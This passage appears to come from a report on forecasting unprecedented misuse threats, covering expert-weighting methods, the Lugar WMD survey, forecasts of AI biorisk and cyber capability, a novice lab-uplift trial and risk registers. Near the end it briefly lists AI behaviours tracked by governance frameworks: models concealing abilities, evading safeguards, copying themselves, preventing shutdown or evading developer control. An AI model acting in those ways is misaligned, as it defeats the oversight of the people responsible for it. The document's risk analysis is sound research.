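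Organisers rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about, but in a Dutch study of property investment they did. Five experts answered seed questions about office rents in large cities, and the investment firm learned the actual rents of its own properties a year later. In Cooke's analysis, weighting the experts by their performance on the city rents gave an accuracy score of 0.35 for the firm's properties, compared with 0.18 for equal weights, and much narrower ranges. The experts' skill carried over from the seed questions to the firm's properties, but both sets of questions were about Dutch rents.

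Vicki Bier, a risk analyst at the University of Wisconsin, tried the approach on terrorism. The project, described in *Calibration of Expert Judgments in Counterterrorism Risk Assessment*, took its seed questions from terrorism databases and asked experts for a median and a 90% range. It compared weighting the experts by performance with weighting them equally after widening everyone's ranges until 90% of them contained the true answers. Most of the methods were more accurate than an individual expert.

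Colson and Cooke's tables include Bier's panel, as well as one on how people respond to different doses of bioterror agents:

| Accuracy score | Terrorism (7 experts, 10 seed questions) | Bioterror agents (12 experts, 12 seed questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring expert | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Equal weights | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Performance weights | 0.39 | 0.68 |

The highest-scoring expert is the one whose accuracy and information scores had the largest product. The last row overstates performance because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. The terrorism panel's best expert failed the usual test, while the bioterror panel's best expert passed comfortably. This may be because the response to a dose depends on biology that experts can study, whereas the number of attacks depends on other people's decisions, but two panels are too few to be sure.

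Bier's results show that experts can answer questions about recorded terrorism better together than alone. They do not show whether the experts who answer those questions best are also the best judges of threats outside the record. A panel on suicide hijacking in 2000 would probably have answered seed questions about past hijackings, such as how many had ended in negotiation. The experts who knew that record best would have received the most weight, and the record suggested that hijackers negotiate. Seed questions about suicide bombings might have given more weight to different experts.

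Testing experts on probabilities is even harder than testing them on quantities. Hanea and Nane describe a version of Cooke's score in which experts sort events into ten groups, with probabilities from 5% to 95%. By one rule of thumb, each group needs enough questions that at least four events can be expected to happen and at least four not to. The 5% group would therefore need 80 questions, and all ten groups together would need 288. A group for events with a 0.1% chance would need 4,000. Hanea and Nane propose a score that should need fewer questions, but a short test still can't show which experts are good at judging one-in-a-thousand chances.

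### How the combining rule changes the answer

Suppose five experts put the chance of an attack next year at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. An organiser might combine these estimates by taking the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the organiser turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

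| Rule | Result | If the highest estimate were 20% | If the lowest estimate were one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.3% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32% | 0.38% | 0.13% |

A £10 million defence that would prevent a £1 billion loss is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 1%. A port or airline that combines the experts' answers using the mean should buy the defence, but one that combines the same answers using either of the other two rules should not.

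The mean makes sense if one of the five experts is right and nobody can tell which. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, and the mean is the overall probability of an attack. Using the mean also gives weight to a lone warning. But almost nine-tenths of the 2.3% comes from one person's estimate, and the mean of the other four is 0.35%.

An organiser who suspects that someone misread the question or mistyped a number has good reason to use the median, because one extreme answer can barely change it. But the median also leaves out the views of a well-informed minority. If the two experts with the highest estimates had both said 50%, the median would still be 0.3%.

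The geometric mean of odds suits estimates that differ by factors of ten, because it treats a move from 0.1% to 1% much like a move from 1% to 10%. It also responds consistently to new evidence. If the police make a discovery that multiplies everyone's odds by ten, the result is 3.1% whether the experts update before or after the organiser combines their estimates. The arithmetic mean gives 13% if the experts update first and 19% if the organiser combines first.

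The rule's weakness is that it is too sensitive to very low estimates. If the expert with the lowest estimate says one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the combined figure falls by more than half, and if any expert says zero, the combined figure is zero. A difference that the expert can't really judge can therefore change the result a lot.

None of the three rules is right for every panel. An organiser who chooses the rule after seeing the estimates can pick the one that gives the answer they want, so it is better to fix the rule beforehand and publish every estimate with the result.

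The evidence on how to combine answers is better for quantities, such as the number of deaths. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' single best guesses contain so many extreme errors that averaging more of them can make the result worse. He recommends asking for ranges and combining the whole distributions. In the beef question, the true answer was 200. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were quite close to 200. Across the 49 studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times as large as the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as with performance weights.

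Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges is also a mistake. If one expert says 0 to 1 and another says 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, which neither believes. Combining their distributions keeps both possibilities.

### Words instead of numbers

Experts give decision-makers many assessments in words rather than numbers. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, what that meant, and Kent said he put the chance of an attack at about 65 percent. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

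Kent proposed tying each phrase to a range of numbers, in an article he published in 1964. Numbers themselves were slower to catch on. Cooke and colleagues mention that the Defense Intelligence Agency adopted numerical probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later because they lacked validation. The current American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, follows Kent's approach:

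| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale suits questions such as whether a government will fall this year. It is much less useful for unprecedented threats, because three of the five estimates in the earlier example are below its lowest value. "Remote" also covers both 1.5% and 4.5%, although an employer might buy a defence if the probability were 4.5% but not if it were 1.5%.

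Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers use it. David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from the reports of the UN's climate panel, which defines its probability phrases in a similar way. Readers took "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the panel intended. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American intelligence scale on 924 people online. Without any guidance, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time on average. Printing the range in brackets after the phrase raised this to 66%, while a link to the full table or a pop-up note made little difference. An analyst who has a number should print it next to the word.

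### Language models as panellists

Because expert panels are slow and expensive, some researchers have replaced the experts with language models. Lorenz and Fritz gave a single model five roles, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert answered with reasons, another copy of the model summarised the answers anonymously, the experts revised their answers, and the program averaged the final estimates. They tried this with two 2025 models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

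The researchers first tested the panels on known results from three benchmarks that record how often various AI agents complete cybersecurity tasks. They hid one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents, using a single round of answers. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was between 0.87 and 0.95. On one of the benchmarks, averaging the other agents' scores for the same type of task already gave a correlation of 0.79.

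They also removed the names and descriptions to see whether the panels were using them. The correlation then fell to about zero or below on Cybench, but it was still about 0.82 on BountyBench because the table of numbers alone revealed much of the answer.

Lorenz and Fritz measured correlation and average error, although they call these results calibration. Filling a gap in a table of similar agents is much easier than judging an attack with no similar cases.

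Lorenz and Fritz then compared the models with people. In an earlier study led by SaferAI's Malcolm Murray, two panels of cybersecurity experts had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malware. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Lorenz and Fritz emphasise that GPT-5.1 was only 5.0 points from one panel, but it must then have been at least 11.6 points from the other. Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from the panel that GPT-5.1 was close to. Since nobody knows the true probability, these distances can't show which panel was most accurate.

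A human panel is useful partly because its members know different things. When Lorenz and Fritz gave all five simulated experts the same role, a generalist forecaster, the average estimates changed by only two or three points. They think this suggests that the method matters more than the roles. The small change also suggests that one model playing five roles gives something much closer to one opinion than to five, so the spread between its answers is a poor measure of how uncertain the estimate is.

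The panels passed tests that Lorenz and Fritz say any reliable estimator must pass, but this doesn't show that their estimates are right for risks that nobody can observe. The models were trained on what people have written, and their estimates may rest on the same assumptions as those of the human experts they match. Lorenz and Fritz suggest testing estimates against staged attacks with controlled outcomes, or comparing them with real incidents over time. Staged attacks could test whether an attacker with certain skills would succeed, but not how many people would try.

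## How earlier expert estimates turned out

Forecasters can now compare a few old estimates with events. Some covered a period that has since ended. In other cases, the experts also forecast something easier to observe than an attack, such as an AI system's test score or the number of beginners who would finish a laboratory task.

### The Lugar survey

In 2004 and 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar, who had co-written a 1991 law on reducing the Soviet nuclear threat, asked experts how likely attacks with weapons of mass destruction were over the next five and ten years. He and his staff invited 132 prominent specialists with a range of political views, and 85 took part. They each gave a single percentage for each kind of attack and were not asked for a range or their reasons.

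| Attack | Average, five years | Average, ten years | Median, ten years | Experts answering 50–59% for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16% | 29% | 20% | 16% |
| Biological | 20% | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| Chemical | 20% | 31% | 15% | 14% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 27% | 40% | 40% | 21% |

The nuclear question covered attacks by governments as well as terrorists, while the other three covered only attacks by terrorists. Experts' answers to each of the four ten-year questions ranged from 0% to 100%.

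Many of the experts chose a number in the fifties, probably 50% itself. On the nuclear question, 13 of the 79 who answered did so, compared with one person in each of the neighbouring ten-point bands. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know, and a yes/no question seems to encourage this. If those 13 people all said 50% but meant 10%, the average should have been about 23%.

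The median chemical estimate was 15% for both the next five years and the next ten. Taken literally, this means that the risk would vanish after 2010, which few of the experts can have believed.

### What a quiet decade proves

None of these attacks had occurred by 2024, when analysts at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published their review of the survey. This result depends partly on how the questions were worded. A sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, but the chemical question was about attacks by terrorists, and Western governments blamed the Syrian government.

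If the four kinds of attack were independent, the survey's averages implied this chance of a decade with none of them:

0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602 ≈ 20%

The average expert's estimates therefore implied a one-in-five chance of a decade with none of these attacks. A forecaster who had given each attack a 2% chance would have put the chance of such a decade at 92%. Both figures assume that the attacks are independent, which is a strong assumption. A group that can make one of these weapons may be able to make another, and the same police work can stop several kinds of plot. The attacks could even be so closely linked that the others happen only in decades with a radiological attack, the most likely kind. The experts' estimates would then imply a 60% chance of a decade with no attacks, the same as the chance of no radiological attack.

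The last column below is for an observer who trusted the survey and the rival equally in 2005.

| Evidence used | Chance of a quiet decade: survey averages | Chance of a quiet decade: 2% for each attack | Trust afterwards, survey to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear question alone | 71% | 98% | 42 to 58 |
| All four, completely linked | 60% | 98% | 38 to 62 |
| All four, independent | 20% | 92% | 18 to 82 |

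The experts as a group probably overestimated these threats, but their nuclear answers alone are very weak evidence of that. Estimates based only on the sixty years without a nuclear attack after Nagasaki were 7% and 14%, and another decade without one does little to show whether they were more accurate than the experts' 29%. The experts may also have been right about the danger, and governments may have reduced it. Lugar wanted more spending on prevention, and 79% of the experts thought their own country was spending too little.

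The Johns Hopkins analysts are harsher, calling the experts' predictions poor partly because so few answered zero or close to it. That doesn't follow, because an expert who gave an attack a 10% chance also expected a decade without one. Their illustrative calculation seems a better guide. They treated the spread of the experts' answers as a prior and updated it on the years without an attack, which lowered the average estimated chance of a nuclear attack within ten years only from 29% to 23%.

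### How the survey's figures spread

Lugar wanted his survey to start a discussion and warned readers that it was "not meant to be a scientific poll". The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory team found 119 documents from 2005 to mid-2023 that cited the survey, and classed 105 of them as uncritical. Fifteen of the 105 raised doubts about the method or possible bias but still used the numbers. Of the 94 documents that quoted specific values, only 14 mentioned how widely the experts had disagreed.

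A New York first responder, in a master's thesis on the city's readiness for a dirty bomb, called the survey perhaps the "most compelling case" for the probability of such an attack. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, also cited the survey. His event tree gave a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism over a decade, the same as the survey's nuclear average. The match is only weak confirmation, because Bunn knew the survey's figures when he published his own and had to choose most of his inputs by judgement.

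Lugar's report also stated that the combined risk of an attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. The Johns Hopkins analysts could not work out where these figures came from. They may come from combining the medians as if the attacks were independent, which gives 48% and 67%. If so, the report's most alarming numbers depended on an assumption it did not state.

Critics of the Lugar survey mostly suspected the experts of exaggerating. Carl Bialik argued in the Wall Street Journal in 2005 that a greater risk makes an arms expert's knowledge more valuable. The philosopher Michael Huemer thought that people who worry about national security are more likely to become experts in it. Both effects are plausible, and either could also affect specialists in AI misuse. The survey can't show how large they are, because Lugar didn't survey a comparison group of people with nothing to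 gain.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

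| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Multiplying the probabilities each group gave to the four results would make the experts' forecasts look about 65 times better than the superforecasters'. That overstates the difference because the results have a common cause, and a forecaster who expected slow progress in 2022 would get all four wrong. Counting them as a single surprise makes the experts' forecasts look about 2.5 times better.

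The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. For an unprecedented attack, the rule that nothing will change gets a perfect score every year until the first attack, so failing to beat it is weaker evidence of poor judgment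 than it may seem. For the same reason, forecasters would find it hard to show that they can beat such rules using threat questions alone.

The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to learn whose views about long-term catastrophes deserved more trust. But the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters had no shared view of those risks that decision-makers could give more weight. Skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may have little to do with judging the chance of an engineered pandemic. Cooke had much the same difficulty with seed questions, which need to be close to the subject to be useful.

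### A capability that arrived early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of biological threats. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) The researchers asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 top generalist forecasters, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

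The participants then considered 13 things that AI might be able to do by early 2026. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments. The median expert thought the risk in 2028 would be 1.5% if AI could do that. The generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The researchers worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on that comparison, and thought AI had probably reached a second of the 13 capabilities.

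Taken literally, the answers mean that the estimate should now be 1.5% instead of 0.3%, but forecasters don't seem to have raised theirs. Later in 2025 the institute asked a panel of 77 people about the risk in 2028, using a slightly broader definition that included epidemics costing over $1 trillion, and the median was again 0.3%. The second panel may have included more sceptics, or some of its members may not have heard about o3. The first panel may also have treated such an early success as a sign that AI would soon be able to do much more. Conditional estimates made that way are hard to use, because the condition can come true without the other changes the expert imagined.

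A decade without such an epidemic would do little to show which figure is better, because the chance of such a decade is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%.

The estimates also depended heavily on policy. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models closed and protected against misuse, and governments required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

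### The laboratory trial

The experts who gave higher estimates assumed that an AI system that does well on a test would also help a person do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Both groups could search the internet.

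The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used a harmless virus in tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes were too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI greatly lowering or greatly raising the chance of success.

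Some results suggested that AI helped a little. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

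Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 77 panellists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts of how many people would complete the core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
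| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mostly because they overestimated what beginners could do without AI. People who have done this work for years may forget how hard it was to learn. But the virologists' figures imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, close to the combined estimate of 1.4, while the superforecasters' figures imply a doubling. With only 17 virologists, the difference between them and the other panellists could be due to chance.

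Three months later, 65 of the panellists answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small given that the results surprised most of them, but it was probably reasonable, because the trial covered beginners using the AI of mid-2025. Much of the risk may come from trained people or from accidents, which the panel's definition included.

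The trial is also relevant to Righetti's model of epidemics, in which he assumed that AI would raise the share of science graduates able to do the laboratory work by ten percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the difference in the trial runs from 9 points lower with AI to 6 points higher. The AI of mid-2025 therefore probably didn't help beginners that much within eight weeks. But Righetti's figure was for a hypothetical future system, and an attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

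One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), gives reasons why such trials might understate or overstate what would happen outside them. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and 40% never uploaded a picture to get help with a problem. But the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find without attracting attention.

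### The worm study

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied a threat that has a partial precedent. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya worms made victims' files unusable. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. The attackers used tools for breaking into Windows computers, which had leaked from the US National Security Agency in April of that year.

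Making such tools, which Halstead and Righetti call "elite exploits", is much harder than the rest of the attack. They asked what would happen if moderately skilled hackers could make them with the help of AI, which had not happened before. They surveyed 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts in July and August 2025, and went back to a smaller group that winter. Respondents imagined that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of such hackers to make an elite exploit within three months. They also assumed that the AI model had no safeguards and that anyone could download it.

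Under those conditions, the median expert gave a 41% chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 15%. These were about 3.5 and 3 times their estimates without the new capability, which implies baselines of about 12% and 5%. There was one attack of about that size between 2009 and 2025, a rate of 6% a year. Nobody can score the 41% and 15% forecasts, because the imagined study never took place.

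The respondents' estimates of total damage were less believable. Without any new AI capability, the median superforecaster expected worms to cost $10 billion in 2026 and the median expert $15 billion, while the historical average is about $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti call these estimates implausible and put more weight on their other methods. The layout of the form may have contributed. Respondents gave a probability to each of several ranges of damage, and the median answers for one of the highest, $1 trillion to $10 trillion, were about 0.1%. A 0.1% chance of $5 trillion in damage adds $5 billion a year to the expected loss, five times the historical average for all such worms. A respondent who meant "almost impossible" could easily have written 0.1%, and nothing in the form would have shown them that 0.0001% was closer to the truth.

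The survey also asked when AI would reach the imagined level. In the study's summary, the median expert's answer was 2031 and the median superforecaster's was 2029, but a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had produced them twice in several hundred attempts.

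Halstead and Righetti do not think their condition has strictly been met, because Anthropic has not released a version without safeguards and no single exploit has had all the features they require. Even so, they write that the forecasts "now appear conservative".

### How firm the pattern is

In these studies, forecasters expected AI to reach particular levels of skill later than it did, and to help beginners in a laboratory more than it did. The evidence for the first error is stronger, because it appeared in three surveys about different subjects. But two of the three are biased toward finding that forecasts were too late. Someone checking in 2026 on a capability forecast for 2030 can find that it arrived early, but can't find that it is late until 2030 has passed. The 2022 tournament avoids this bias because its questions had fixed dates, and its forecasters still clearly underestimated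 AI's progress.

The studies are also less independent than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute ran or helped run all of these AI surveys, and Righetti co-authored both the laboratory trial and the worm study. Their questions probably share strengths and weaknesses, and a different organisation might get different answers.

The evidence for the second error comes mainly from one trial with nine successes, and from models that are now well over a year old. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notes. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on a part of the DNA task that needed only a computer. Hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle. Of the 77 people with AI, 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and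 12 of those 29 succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. If they are right, the panel's forecast of 27% was too high partly because it was early, and it may come true a few years late.

There is already evidence that AI helps more with work done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. The gap between computer work and physical work seems to persist even among professionals. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it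 in the laboratory. So the claim that AI helps less with physical work than with computer work looks fairly secure, but the claim that it barely helps beginners in the laboratory is only about 2025.

Neither the subject experts nor the superforecasters were consistently better. The experts were less wrong about AI test scores, while the superforecasters were closer on the laboratory trial and gave the earlier date for elite exploits. Choosing a panel by its members' titles, or by their general forecasting record, would have meant picking the worse group on at least one of these subjects.

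None of the AI results show how many people would try to carry out an attack, which Righetti considered among the weakest parts of his model. Experts in the biorisk and worm studies did estimate the overall chance of a disaster, as Lugar's respondents had. Of these three studies, only Lugar's survey has reached the end of its forecast period, and the outcome could not show much about how accurate its forecasts were.

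After seeing the results, the panel predicted that 7% of participants with AI would complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, since they seem to stay close to the result of one trial, and models have improved since then. The panel also estimated outbreak risk for several possible results. Parry and colleagues report that the median risk for 2028 would be 0.7% if 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The original trial cost $1.9 million, and METR has proposed running one about every six months. Because the panel has already said how much its estimate would change, a repeat could update that estimate without another argument about what the result means.

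## Rating unprecedented misuse in AI risk registers

Few people who set budgets read forecasting studies. They are more likely to see the result as a colour-coded row in a risk register, where the panel's range of estimates and its arguments may have been reduced to a score from 1 to 5.

### How a row becomes a colour

A row in a risk register normally contains a short description of the risk, its likelihood and impact, the countermeasures, and an owner, the person or department that has to act. The assessor puts the likelihood into one of several bands and does the same with the impact. The two bands meet in one cell of a grid called a risk matrix, and the risk gets that cell's colour, which the matrix's designer chose in advance.

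Emergency planners in an English county use Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), for example. It has five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five impact bands, from very low to very high. Its colours stand for low, moderate, severe and critical risk.

Tony Cox, who with Brown devised the example of the attacker with two plans, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that this procedure can rank risks in the wrong order. In his example, probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, and the dividing line between "low" and "high" is 0.5. Two lows make a low rating, two highs make a high rating, and one of each makes a medium rating. He then considered risks whose probability is 0.75 minus their impact, so that worse outcomes are less likely:

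| Impact | Probability | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every medium risk in this set has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a manager who dealt with the medium risks first would do worse than one who chose at random. This pattern is realistic because severe events are usually rarer than mild ones, as Clauset and Woodard found for terrorist attacks. Cox also estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

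Making the bands grow by a constant factor reduces the problem. Each of the Cabinet Office's likelihood bands covers a range about five times as high as the one before. If the impact bands are also five times apart, one extra point on either score multiplies the expected loss by about five. The sum of the two scores is then a fair guide to expected loss, and two risks can be in the wrong order only if their totals differ by one.

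Many organisations multiply the scores instead. If each band is five times the one below it, a risk with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1 has roughly the same expected loss as one scored 3 and 3 or one scored 1 and 5, but their products are 5, 9 and 5. Multiplying therefore favours middling risks over improbable catastrophes, which is a problem when rating unprecedented attacks.

Neither rule works in the extreme bands. The top impact band has no upper limit, so 2,000 deaths and 2 million can get the same score. The bottom likelihood band goes down to zero, so an attack with a 1 in 600 chance of happening within two years gets the same score as nuclear terrorism, which Mueller estimates has a 1 in 3 billion chance each year.

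### How Britain scores an attack

The latest edition of the UK government's risk register, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July. It covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. Departments score the harm from each in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The government's guide to the register puts terrorist attacks in public places in the top likelihood band and the second-highest impact band. Cyber attacks are in the 5–25% likelihood band, with a moderate impact.

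Officials have not published a formula for turning intent, capability and vulnerability into a two-year likelihood. They use the intelligence agencies' standard scale of probability phrases, which is too coarse for the register at the low end. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), "remote chance" covers everything from 0 to 5%, a range that contains three of the register's five likelihood scores. An analyst who judges the chance of an attack to be remote still has to choose between 1, 2 and 3. Many unprecedented attacks will be in this range.

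The choice of scenario also changes a risk's position in the matrix. On the curve that Clauset and Woodard fitted to terrorist attacks, an attack five times as deadly is about 9.5 times as rare (5^1.4). If each impact and likelihood band is five times the one below it, an official who makes the "reasonable worst case" five times worse moves the risk up one row and about one and a half columns to the left, even if the official has learned nothing new about the threat.

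Some register entries are averages of several risks. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that the 2023 edition showed all cyber attack risks as a single average position, and the 2025 edition did the same for conventional attacks on infrastructure. Officials group risks partly to protect sensitive information. But if one scenario scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, and another scores 1 and 5, the average is 3 for both, which describes neither scenario.

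Other registers could copy one feature of the British method. Officials give each score a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the score and outside events that might change it. They show the uncertainty as lines extending from the risk's position on the matrix.

AI has no entry of its own in the UK's National Risk Register. The government treats it as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem rather than a single event, and covers it in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Departments must also show how AI would affect the events in the register. The 2026 guide notes that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to start. This approach works for attacks already in the register, such as the attack on water infrastructure that Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists among the new scenarios.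 But an entirely new kind of AI incident would have no existing entry for departments to adjust.

In February 2026 a minister was asked in Parliament whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. He replied that a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, already included them (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He gave no likelihood or impact for them.

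### Tests for taking an AI threat seriously

AI companies and lawmakers also have to decide which threats to list in a risk register at all. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it prioritizes risks that are "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". These criteria come from the framework's second version, published in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

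OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls a risk plausible if someone can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm" that advanced AI makes possible. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk is "net new" if nobody could have caused the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.

Plausibility is the easiest of the five requirements to satisfy, because it requires a path to harm but not a probability. The measurability requirement excludes more risks. OpenAI can test whether a model finds software flaws, but no test of a model can show how many people would want to attack. That number was among the weakest inputs to Righetti's epidemic estimate. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers.

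OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of "research" categories for threats that don't yet meet all the criteria. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the list includes models that conceal their abilities, evade safeguards, or try to copy themselves or prevent a shutdown.

The European Commission published its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. It requires more analysis than OpenAI's criteria do. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to write scenarios for each "systemic risk", model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity in numbers, in words or as a position on a matrix. The list of systemic risks always includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code helps companies comply with the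 EU's AI Act, which covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, also relies on foreseeability. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which it defines as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a disaster above a certain size in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

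| | Which threats count | Smallest harm that counts | Must the company estimate a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Those that meet the five criteria | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies | Significant effect on the EU market | Yes, in words or numbers |
| SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" risks of three kinds | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | No |

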